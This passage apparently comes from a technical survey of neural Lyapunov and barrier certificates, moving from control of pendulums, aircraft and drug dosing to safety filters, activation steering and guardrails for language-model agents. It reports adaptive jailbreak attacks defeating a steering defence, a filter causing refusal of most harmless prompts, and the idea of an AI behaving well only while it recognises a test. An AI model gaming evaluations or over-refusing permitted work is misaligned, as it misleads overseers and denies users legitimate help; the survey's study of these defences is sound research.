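Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, apply this idea to the reach-while-avoid certificates of Mandal and colleagues. The ordinary certificate requires V to fall by at least ε between the current state x and the predicted next state. The robust one requires

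V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of the prediction,

where "within δ" means that no state variable is off by more than δ. One way to achieve this is to limit how steep V is. If V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, and falls by at least r at each step of the model, it still falls as long as δ is below r/L. With r = 0.01 and L = 1, the proof tolerates errors of just under 0.01.

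They tested three training methods on a simulated pendulum and on the docking spacecraft. They used a verifier to find the largest error each certificate tolerates. They also ran each policy against errors chosen at every step to raise V as much as possible.

| Training method | Pendulum: certified error | Pendulum: success at error 0.01 | Docking: certified error | Docking: success at error 0.03 |
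|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
| Limit on the slope of V | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |
| Extra decrease, based on the slope | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Search for the worst errors | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |

On the pendulum, the best method tolerates 5.6 times the error of the standard one. (The abstract's figure of 4.6 times is the size of the increase.) These tolerances are still small. In the one-variable example, a factor of 2.01 instead of 2 shifts the next state by 0.009 when the error is 0.9.

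The slope argument also has a gap in these experiments. Wang and colleagues fix V at 1.2 on unsafe states and −10 in the goal, so V jumps at the borders of these sets and has no slope limit there. The certified errors in the table do not depend on the slope argument, because the verifier checked the robust condition directly.

Random errors were much less harmful than chosen ones. With random errors of up to 0.05, every policy, including the standard ones, succeeded in every run. Chosen errors a fifth as large made the standard pendulum policy fail in most runs. A field test under ordinary noise could therefore miss a weakness that a robust certificate would rule out.

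A disturbance that doesn't disappear at the target weakens the conclusion, just as a learned correction with a constant limit did: the proof shows that the system ends up near the target, not that it reaches it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* proves this kind of result in continuous time. Its condition is

∇V·f + ‖∇V G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where f is the modelled motion under the policy, G describes how the disturbance enters, ε(x) is a known limit on its size, and ω is positive away from the target. The second term is the fastest rise in V that the disturbance can cause. The condition must hold everywhere in the certified region except in a small ball around the target.

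For a pendulum with a varying outside torque and unmodelled friction, the certified region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the box of states, compared with 23 per cent for a linear-quadratic regulator and 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. The largest system was a robot arm with eight state variables, two more than the planar quadrotor of Long and colleagues, but the proof shows only that the arm ends up near its target. Verifying the arm's decrease condition took about nine and a half hours on a graphics processor.

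The paper also explains how to treat model error as a disturbance, provided someone can supply a limit on that error. The guarantee is then only as strong as the limit, and the paper leaves open how to find it. The limit also depends on the policy, because a steeper policy magnifies errors in the model of the actuator. In the running example, u = −2.9x gives x' = −0.9x on the model, which settles. If the actuator delivers 10 per cent more than the policy commands, the same policy gives x' = −1.19x, which diverges. With the same faulty actuator, the gentler u = −1.5x gives x' = 0.35x, which still settles.

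### Dynamics estimated from data

When nobody knows the equations, engineers can estimate them from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes that the dynamics have the form

dx/dt = A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions, such as x, u and x², and A contains unknown coefficients. Each measurement consists of a state, an action and the resulting rate of change. Without noise, enough varied measurements determine A exactly, and the search for a policy and a Lyapunov function can proceed as if the model had been known from the start.

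The measurements have to be varied because data from routine operation may not show how the machine would behave under a different policy. Suppose that x' = ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and that all data come from a machine running under u = −1.5x. If the error halves at each step, then a − 1.5b = 0.5. This fits a = 2 and b = 1, but it also fits a = 3.5 and b = 2. Under a gentler policy, u = −1.2x, the first system multiplies its error by 0.8 and the second by 1.1. No amount of data from the old policy can therefore settle whether the new one is stable. The study avoids this problem by requiring that, across the measurements, no function in Z is a combination of the others.

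In its iron-ball example, an electromagnet holds the ball at a gap of 7 millimetres, and the verified box of states extends 1.5 millimetres to either side. Because the 50 measurements came from a noise-free simulation and Z contained exactly the six functions in the simulated equations, the method recovered those equations perfectly. The experiment tests the training and the proof, but not whether 50 measurements of a real magnet would be enough.

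Leaving a function out of Z can be harder to notice than getting a coefficient wrong. Suppose the real system is x' = 2x + u + x³, and all measurements come from within 0.1 of the target, where the cubic term contributes at most 0.001 and looks like noise. An engineer who leaves it out gets the model x' = 2x + u and a proof that u = −1.5x brings the system to the target from any starting point. On the real system, the next error is 0.5x + x³, which is larger than x once x exceeds 0.71.

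For noisy data, the study requires V to fall under every set of coefficients that fits the measurements, given a known limit on the noise. It tests this on a simulated pendulum, with errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change and none in the measured states. The proof succeeds with 50 measurements and with up to 1,000, but the study reports that the proof gets harder as measurements are added. It attributes this to the method's limit on total noise, which grows with each measurement. Limiting the noise in each measurement separately would avoid the problem, because an extra measurement could then only rule out sets of coefficients.

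The last part of the stability proof is also less rigorous than the rest. Close to the target, the study replaces dReal with an argument that needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed-loop equations. It uses the largest curvature found at sampled states as that limit, which could be too low. For the iron ball, the conclusion holds unless this value underestimates the true maximum by more than about a third.

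### Randomness and guaranteed probabilities

A robust certificate assumes that the worst disturbance may occur at every step. For gusts or sensor noise this can be too demanding, and a certificate for random systems requires only that V does not rise on average. Suppose the factor in the running example is 2 or 2.6 with equal probability, independently at each step. The policy u = −1.5x then multiplies the error by 0.5 or by 1.1. V = x² rises by 21 per cent half the time, but its average after one step is

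(0.25 + 1.21)/2 = 0.73

times its current value.

Such a function gives a bound on probability through Ville's inequality. If V is never negative and does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most V(x₀)/c. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with one pound, plays fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 pounds.

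If the system starts at an error of 0.2, V starts at 0.04. The error can leave the interval between −0.9 and 0.9 only if V reaches 0.81, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most 4.9 per cent. The true probability is much lower, about 1 in 63,000, because the error has to grow on at least 16 separate occasions. The function |x|⁷ also falls on average and is a better certificate, giving a limit of about 1 in 37,000. The choice of V therefore affects how close the limit is to the true probability, even for the same policy and system.

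*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several conditions for verifying that a system reaches a goal while avoiding danger. One uses a function V of the system's state that is never negative, at most 1 at every start and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the goal, V must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step from any state where V is at most 1/(1 − p). The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. For p = 95 per cent, V must be at least 20 at unsafe states. For a failure rate of one in a million, it must be at least a million, so a network representing V would have to be accurate over a very wide range of values.

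Some specifications are impossible to meet under common assumptions about noise. A Gaussian disturbance has a small chance of being arbitrarily large. Cao and colleagues point out that a system with such noise added at each step has zero probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever. The system may still be very likely to reach its goal before it leaves the set. For a machine without a final goal, the specification needs a time limit. If the chance of leaving is at least one in a million per step and the machine takes 100 steps per second, its chance of still being safe after 2.8 hours is at most 37 per cent.

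Similar results exist for continuous time. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, train a network to approximate a random version of Zubov's equation and derive conditions that dReal can check. If V falls on average everywhere below the level c except at the target, the system stays below c and converges with probability at least

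1 − V(x₀)/c.

With V = x², the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 75 per cent for a start halfway to the boundary, but only 19 per cent for a start nine-tenths of the way. It also assumes that the randomness vanishes at the target. This holds for an uncertain gain, whose effect shrinks with the error, but not for gusts of wind, which keep pushing a drone after it reaches the target.

All these probabilities depend on the assumed distribution. The conditions that Cao and colleagues compare apply to disturbances drawn independently at each step. If the factor 2.6 comes from a wet road, it lasts as long as the road is wet, and the error grows at every step of the journey. A factor that is 2.6 on half of all days has the same long-run average as one that changes at random from step to step, but it is far more dangerous.

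### Sensors, cameras and the estimated state

The policy also needs to know the state, and a real machine has only an estimate of it. If a sensor reads x + e instead of x, the policy outputs u = −1.5(x + e) and the loop becomes

x' = 0.5x − 1.5e.

If the sensor error e stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the proof shows only that the true error ends up within 0.3 of zero, three times the largest sensor error. The machine also needs a margin when it checks whether it is inside its certified region. If the region ends at 0.9, a reading of 0.85 may come from a true error of 0.95.

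An engineer may be able to justify a limit on e for a distance sensor, but this is much harder for a camera. A network has to work out the position from thousands of pixels, and the same position produces different images at dawn, in rain or through a dirty lens. The limit would have to hold for all of these images, and no equation describes them all. In Cofer's tests of a taxiing aircraft, the monitors had to intervene when networks trained on images from one part of the day were used at another.

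One way to bring images into a proof is to model the camera with another neural network. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that represent other variation between images. They then connected it to the controller, so that a verifier could treat the two as a single network with a handful of inputs instead of one per pixel. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not apply to a wet runway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

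Safety filters depend on the same estimate, as in the example of the braking car with the faulty distance sensor. If a filter works on a learned summary of the image instead of a physical state, somebody also has to show that every image of a real danger maps to the unsafe region of the summary.

### Joining the proofs into one claim

A complete system contains a network, ordinary software and a physical process, and different tools handle them best. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* describes how to connect their results. An engineer writes down a property ψ of the network alone and proves two statements:

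1. The trained network N satisfies ψ.
2. For every function f that satisfies ψ, the system with f as its controller is safe.

A neural network verifier proves the first statement. People prove the second, a theorem about the software and the physics, in an interactive theorem prover. Together, the two statements imply that the system with N is safe.

The paper's first example is a car that a crosswind pushes sideways. At each time step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the car moves by its own sideways velocity plus the wind. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change in velocity. Its required property is

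|N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25, whenever s and r are both at most 3.25 in size.

The expression 2s − r is roughly where the car would be next if it continued as before, and the network has to cancel most of it. Working through the equations gives the largest possible distance from the centre of the road at the next step:

| Source | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Network's deviation from 2s − r | 1.25 |
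| Change in the wind | 1 |
| Error in the current reading, counted twice | 0.5 |
| Error in the previous reading | 0.25 |
| Total | 3 |

If the road extends 3 units to each side, the car is still on it. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the network's property applies again, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives. With a worse sensor, whose error could reach 0.3, the total in the table would be 3.15 and the proof would fail.

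Engineers can verify the network without considering the wind, and prove the theorem without examining the network's weights. They can therefore retrain the network without redoing the theorem, as long as the new network satisfies the same property. The proof holds for any length of time, unlike most proofs that follow the closed loop forwards.

Mistakes can occur when the two proofs are combined. The car's network, for example, takes each reading in rescaled form, (s + 4)/8, so a proof about unscaled readings would apply to a different controller. To reduce this risk, the paper uses Vehicle, a specification language in which the engineer writes the property once, including the rescaling. Vehicle then translates it for the network verifier and for any of four theorem provers. The combined proof still depends on the verifier's result being correct, and now also on Vehicle's translation.

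The second example is a device that gives repeated doses of a drug. A network chooses each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. The property required of the network is that the current concentration plus the peak amount the new dose will later add stays within this limit. If the limit is 30 and the current concentration is 22, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak.

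This is sufficient because the theorem requires doses to be far enough apart that each one peaks before the next is given. Earlier doses are then wearing off, so their contribution to the total can only fall. The proof covers any number of doses and takes about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq.

The published files show how easily a small mismatch can arise. The theorem requires a dose of zero when the concentration is exactly at the limit. The network's properties, as printed in the exported Rocq file, guarantee only that the dose there is positive and below 0.001, so they do not imply the theorem's assumption. With the file's own parameters, such a dose raises the concentration by at most about 0.00004, which hardly matters for a limit of 30, but a similar mismatch in another system could be larger.

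The proof also applies only to a simplified model of a patient, which treats the body as a single volume of blood. The network receives the exact concentration that this model predicts, whereas a real device would have to measure or estimate it. The verifier checks the network for particular rates of absorption and elimination, so a patient with different rates needs a new check.

### What aviation regulators ask for

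Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on evidence about how developers build a learned system and where it may operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them, and whose models stay fixed after approval. The agency asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the model performs on unseen data. Developers can use formal proof as evidence, but the agency does not generally require it.

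The operating conditions in such guidance are broader than a certified region because they include weather, lighting and the people involved. A Lyapunov or barrier function covers only the variables in its model.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with uses where a failure would do less harm. It also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. This distinction matters for certificates because a proof about a neural policy applies to one set of weights. A policy that keeps learning therefore needs a new proof after each update, unless its structure guarantees the property for all weights or a safety filter enforces it.

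## Barrier functions and safety filters for language models

Safety filters are attractive for large language models because they require no proof about the policy they correct. These models have billions of weights, far more than the verifiers described earlier can handle. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several research groups have treated this process as a system to control.

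A safety filter needs a state, dynamics and a barrier. For a braking car, physics supplies all three. The state is the car's distance and speed, the dynamics are the laws of motion, and the barrier is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. For a language model, researchers have to choose all three themselves. Assessing each method therefore means identifying its state, dynamics and barrier, and exactly what its proof covers.

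### Filtering the next token

The most direct choice of state is the text written so far. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) proposed a filter that uses this state, and *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) tested it more fully. The next state is the current text x with one token t appended. This dynamics model is exact, which is almost never true of models of physical machines.

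The barrier is a learned scorer. Miyaoka and Inoue wanted text with a positive tone, so they used RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify sentiment. It divides a total of 1 between "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and the barrier is

h(x) = positive − max(negative, neutral).

The filter permits a token only if

h(x + t) ≥ r·h(x),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its current score that the text must keep. This is the barrier condition for systems that move in steps.

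Suppose the text scores 0.5 and r is 0.4, so the next score must be at least 0.2. The model gives probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three tokens that would bring the score to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The filter removes the first token and rescales the other two to 60 and 40 per cent. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all distributions that exclude the forbidden tokens, this one is closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

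If the text starts with a score of at least zero and the filter finds a permitted token at every step, the score never becomes negative. But Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that a permitted token always exists, whereas one can prove that the braking car always has a permitted action. When r = 1, the filter permits only tokens that do not lower the score, and the score cannot exceed 1, so the filter could reach a point where no token is permitted.

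They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, starting from the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. They used another language model to judge how natural and positive the results were.

| Fraction r | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
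| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With r = 0 the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects any token leading to a negative score. Values of r up to 0.8 did about as well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the barrier condition to the blocklist. The 2024 test had fewer rejections with the barrier condition, but it used only one opening sentence.

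With r = 1, one of the texts became "#fantastic story. #lovely #fun #easter". Its score never fell, but it was no longer normal English. In the 2024 test, the blocklist allowed a text that told a young researcher "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." Both texts satisfied the filter's condition at every token. The problem was the scorer, which doesn't distinguish a string of cheerful hashtags from a kind reply. Miyaoka and Inoue add that RoBERTa was trained on complete texts and may score fragments such as "It is a" incorrectly.

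Judging fragments can also make the filter too strict. It may reject "You are clumsy" even if the sentence would have ended in praise. A second version therefore draws three tokens at a time from the model and scores the result. It produced no non-positive texts, while a method that picks the best-scoring of two candidates produced them 30 per cent of the time, and none when picking from five. If the same scorer also classified the final texts, the filter's rule guarantees a count of zero, and the result doesn't show that a reader would find the texts positive.

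### Steering hidden activations

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) intervenes inside the model instead. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. *BarrierSteer* uses the hidden state z at layer 20, which has 1,536 numbers in the smallest model tested.

The barrier was trained on responses to adversarial prompts, which an automatic classifier labeled as safe or unsafe. Each hidden state received the label of its whole response, which gave about 2.75 million examples per model. Four small networks then learned to score the states so that all four scores are at least zero for a safe state and at least one is negative for an unsafe state. A smooth formula combines the four scores into a single barrier B.

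They do not model how a language model gets from one hidden state to the next. They assume that the filter can choose the step freely. If the model moves from the previous token's hidden state to a new one that violates the barrier, the filter replaces this step with the nearest step u for which

∇B·u + αB ≥ 0,

where α sets the strength of the correction. For a single barrier the solution has the same form as the projection formula of Donti and colleagues. It takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

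The paper's theorem shows that a state inside the learned safe set stays there and a state outside approaches it exponentially, provided that the barrier is smooth and hidden states move as in the simplified model. The network's design ensures smoothness, but real hidden states move in finite jumps, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected state may still lie outside the safe set. At their usual strength, α = 0.01, the theorem requires the violation to shrink by only 1 per cent per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

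Language models also differ from vehicles in how a correction carries forward. A car that steers left is further left at the next moment. In a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, an edit at layer 20 affects the next token's state at that layer only through the choice of token, so the filter has to correct each new state separately.

Tran and colleagues measured how often ten attack methods produced harmful text. They had also used nine of the methods to generate the training data, though with different harmful requests. The tenth was an adaptive attack that searched for prompts that defeat the defended model. The table gives the attacks' success rates without and with the filter, plus the share of school mathematics problems solved.

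| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

On Gemma, the known attacks never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time, with large differences between training runs. The same automatic classifier labelled the training data and judged the results, so any harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the labels and the results.

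Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. It fell just as far at a tenth of the steering strength and under several other steering methods, so the barrier may not be the cause. Raising the steering strength, α, to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on Qwen to 2.7 per cent. But the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts, up from 29 per cent at the usual strength, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56 to 38 per cent.

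In another test, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen, one for each category of harm. The model gave harmful answers to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts without a filter, 4.7 per cent on average with one barrier, and 0.9 per cent with all 14 merged. The merging formula is

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb₁₄)),

where b₁ to b₁₄ are the separate scores. For large κ, B is close to the lowest score, as it should be if every constraint must hold. Tran and colleagues used κ = 0.01. If all the scores equal b, the formula then gives B = b − 264, so a state counts as safe only if its scores average at least 264. Unless the scores run that high, the merged safe set is empty and the theorem about staying inside it says nothing. With κ = 10, much closer to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 8.5 per cent, worse than with a single barrier. The 0.9 per cent may therefore reflect a very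 strong push on the hidden states more than 14 constraints working together.

Tran and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee. Their theorem concerns the learned barrier, and later layers can still turn a hidden state that scores as safe into harmful text.

### Controlling only the first token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proves a stronger theorem. The state consists of the vectors for all the tokens in the prompt. Depth in the network serves as time, and the paper approximates the vectors' changes from layer to layer as continuous motion. It adds one token to the front of the prompt, and a controller can steer that token's vector in any way as the prompt passes through the layers.

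The last token's vector determines the next word, so the barrier is

h = γ − (toxicity score of the last token),

where γ is the highest permitted score. The controller cannot change the last token directly. It works through attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector draws on the others.

A system with two numbers shows the idea. Let w stand for the first token and y for the last token's score, with

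dw/dt = u and dy/dt = cw,

where c is the strength of attention. If the score must stay below 1, then h = 1 − y and dh/dt = −cw. As with the car's distance to the wall, this rate does not contain the action u. Differentiating once more gives −cu. As long as c is not zero, some u produces any second derivative the controller needs, and applying the barrier condition twice keeps the score below its limit.

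In the full model, a matrix replaces c. Silvestre and colleagues show that, for almost every choice of attention weights, this matrix lets the first token push the last one in any direction. Any smooth score is then a barrier function if its slope is nonzero at the edge of the safe set and, within the region considered, everywhere beyond it. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the design of the controller to later work. Each pass through the network produces one token, and every pass has to start inside the safe set.

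*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and explains its limits. "Almost every choice of weights" applies to one state at a time, so a given language model may still have states where the first token loses its influence. Similarly, for any fixed y, a − y is non-zero for almost every a, yet for each a there is a y that makes it zero. Anyone using the theorem therefore has to check the model over the whole region first.

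Weak influence is also a problem, because the theorem sets no limit on the control input u, which must be a thousand times larger if c is 0.001 than if c is 1. A smooth score on a closed surface has a highest and a lowest point, where its slope is zero. Singh and colleagues' guarantee requires a non-zero slope throughout the region it covers, so they exclude the area around such points.

Their filter keeps the score a set distance below the threshold, while the original kind only keeps it below. They tested both on a model with two tokens and one attention head. Without disturbances, neither filter let the score cross the threshold. When an adversary slightly disturbed the controller's action, the score crossed in 55 per cent of runs with the original kind of filter and 18 per cent with theirs, which used 56 times as much control effort. They state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical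 model and the score, not to deployed language models. Deployed models have separate layers, limited numerical precision and random sampling of tokens, which the mathematical model leaves out.

### A proof about the wrong quantity

The theorem holds for almost any score, so it does not depend on what the score measures. If someone had trained the toxicity classifier with its labels swapped, harmless text would score high, the theorem would still apply, and a perfect controller would keep the model away from harmless text. The proof shows that the controller can keep the score below a limit, but it provides no evidence that the score tracks harm.

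In principle, a safety margin could connect the two. Singh and colleagues show how to do this when a smooth score replaces a classifier unsuited to their calculations. If the smooth score and the classifier's score differ by at most η at every state, and the filter keeps the smooth score at least ε below the threshold, the classifier's score stays at least ε − η below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a maximum error of 0.05, the classifier's score never exceeds 0.45.

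Applying the same argument to harm would require a true harmfulness score for every text and a bound on the classifier's error. Accuracy on a test set doesn't provide that bound. A classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can still make large errors on the rest, and attackers look for those cases. The adaptive attack on Gemma succeeded this way against a barrier that had stopped every known attack.

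For physical machines, the barrier is often easy to define. It can be the distance to a wall, for example, where zero means a collision. The dynamics and the sensors are harder. For the token filter, the dynamics are known exactly, but nobody can write down the barrier.

### A guardrail that learns from outcomes

A different approach is to define danger by what happens in the world after the model acts. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, did this for language models that work as agents, choosing actions instead of only writing text. (Pandya and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.)

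They start with a margin ℓ, which is negative when the system has failed. In driving, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In shopping, it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The value of a state is the lowest margin that will ever occur if the guardrail does its best from now on:

V = max over policies of (min over future times of ℓ).

For the braking car, if ℓ is the distance to the wall, V is the same barrier as before, d − v²/10, but the best manoeuvre has to be learned in training.

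The guardrail also estimates Q, the lowest future margin if the agent first takes a given action. If Q is positive for the proposed action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail uses the same network to substitute the action with the highest Q. Q is an average over random outcomes, so an action with equal chances of a future margin of 3 or −1 would pass.

If Q were exact and nothing random happened, the guardrail would prevent every avoidable failure. Pandya and colleagues approximated Q by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B with reinforcement learning in a simulator, and no proof covers the trained network.

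In the driving test, a simulated vehicle had to pass obstacles by steering left, right or straight ahead. The guardrail received only a written description of the vehicle's position and surroundings. The table shows the results when each system chose every action.

| System | Failed | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 13.2% | 85.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 18.8% | 77.3% |
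| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 59.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.8% | 22.8% |

A model with a billion weights came within six percentage points of a filter that used the true state. The large models were not trained for the task and date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The tests also used only one simulated environment, and a failure rate of 18.8 per cent would be unacceptable in a real car.

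The guardrail was worse at detection than at steering. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which it could not, so it let the other 44 per cent through. A control-theoretic proof of safety would require the learned safe set to be invariant, but this one contains states from which the fallback fails.

The shopping test was much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The guardrail had to bring each cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without any training for the task. The untrained version of the guardrail's model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that training helped, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that a large model may already handle familiar tasks of this kind.

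In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. Its advice cut failures from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, and in one run the guardrail stressed the danger and put its instruction in capital letters.

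### Foresight and recovery without a proof

Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that this fails in two ways when a model acts in the world. An action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which every continuation ends in harm. Blocking an action can also cause harm. For example, a car that receives no steering command near an obstacle keeps moving towards it.

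In one experiment, three language models drove a simulated vehicle under different guardrails. One guardrail followed the design of LlamaGuard, a widely used output classifier, and learned to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. When it predicted a failure, it stopped the simulation. This gave the lowest failure rate, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail, and a real car cannot stop instantly.

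Pandya and colleagues then paired this classifier with a separate recovery policy, which had failed in only 16.2 per cent of runs when it drove by itself. The pair did little better than the classifier alone, because the classifier warned only when the next action would cause a failure, and by then the recovery policy often could not avoid it. The jointly trained guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models, although it was trained with only the smallest.

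This is a good reason to prefer such a guardrail to one that only refuses, even without a proof. However, the guardrail depends on a simulator that reports the outcomes people care about. Driving and shopping carts are easy to simulate, but the effects of an email or a change to a company's software are not. The guardrail also learns one fixed specification, so it must be retrained for each new requirement.

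| Method | State | Dynamics | Barrier | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | text so far | adding a token (exact) | sentiment scorer | the score stays at or above zero while permitted tokens exist |
| Tran and colleagues | hidden state at one layer | the filter sets each step freely | networks trained on labelled responses | progress towards the learned safe set, in the simplified dynamics |
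| Silvestre and colleagues | vectors of all tokens | continuous approximation of a transformer | almost any smooth score | the first token can keep the score below a limit, if its influence never vanishes |
| Pandya and colleagues | simulated world, described in text | simulator | learned estimate of the lowest future margin | nothing about the trained guardrail |

### A certificate for tool calls

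A guarantee about consequences is possible if the state is simple enough. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) study agents that act by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file. They reduce an agent's whole history to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether it has already made an irreversible call.

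The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one set of facts to another after each type of call. Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and give each estimate a margin of error. A program then computes an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls, assuming the worst probabilities within these margins and the worst choice of permitted calls. It forbids types of call until the limit is low enough. The limit holds, with a chosen confidence, for any agent behind the filter, so a new language model does not need a new certificate.

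Showing that a harm is rare takes a lot of data. Suppose a type of call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 1,000 such calls, all harmless. If the method has to estimate 20 combinations of state and call with 95 per cent confidence overall, its upper bound on the chance of harm is still 5.8 per cent per call. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 33,000 harmless calls.

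In a simulated file system, seven agents, six of them based on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. The certificate holds only if the chosen facts contain everything in the history that affects what happens next and engineers list every possible outcome of each call. It also covers only the harms that the facts describe. If no fact records whether a message contains private data, an agent can leak that data without reaching an unsafe state.

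Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can always stop safely and hand control to a person. This is often reasonable for an agent that edits files, but it fails for the moving car in Pandya and colleagues' argument.

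## The argument for extending certification to general agents

Baheri and Wei could certify an agent's tool calls because a few true-or-false facts described everything that mattered. An agent that writes software, spends money and negotiates with strangers has no such short description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should still have to give a quantitative guarantee for AI systems above some level of risk, and describes how they might produce one.

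### The case for a guarantee

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Engineers who certify a drone use the same three components, but their model covers only twelve numbers. The proposal's world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

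The certificate proves that the specification holds when the agent acts in any world the model allows. People get the protection they want only if the model allows the actual world, the specification excludes the harms they fear, and somebody can find the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing may miss a serious failure, especially one that an attacker is looking for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI that recognises a test might also behave well only while the test lasts. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using theory as well as tests, though engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections, and don't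 prove that a bridge can never fall.

The approach does not require every component to be perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the specification holds in every possible world). A developer can combine levels, for example by using a precise model of the sensors and a cruder one of the people nearby. For a strong guarantee, however, the verifier must at least be able to report how much of the possible cases it has not covered.

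Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. Even if this claim is wrong, there may still be a good case for guarantees where they are possible.

### A world model that includes other people

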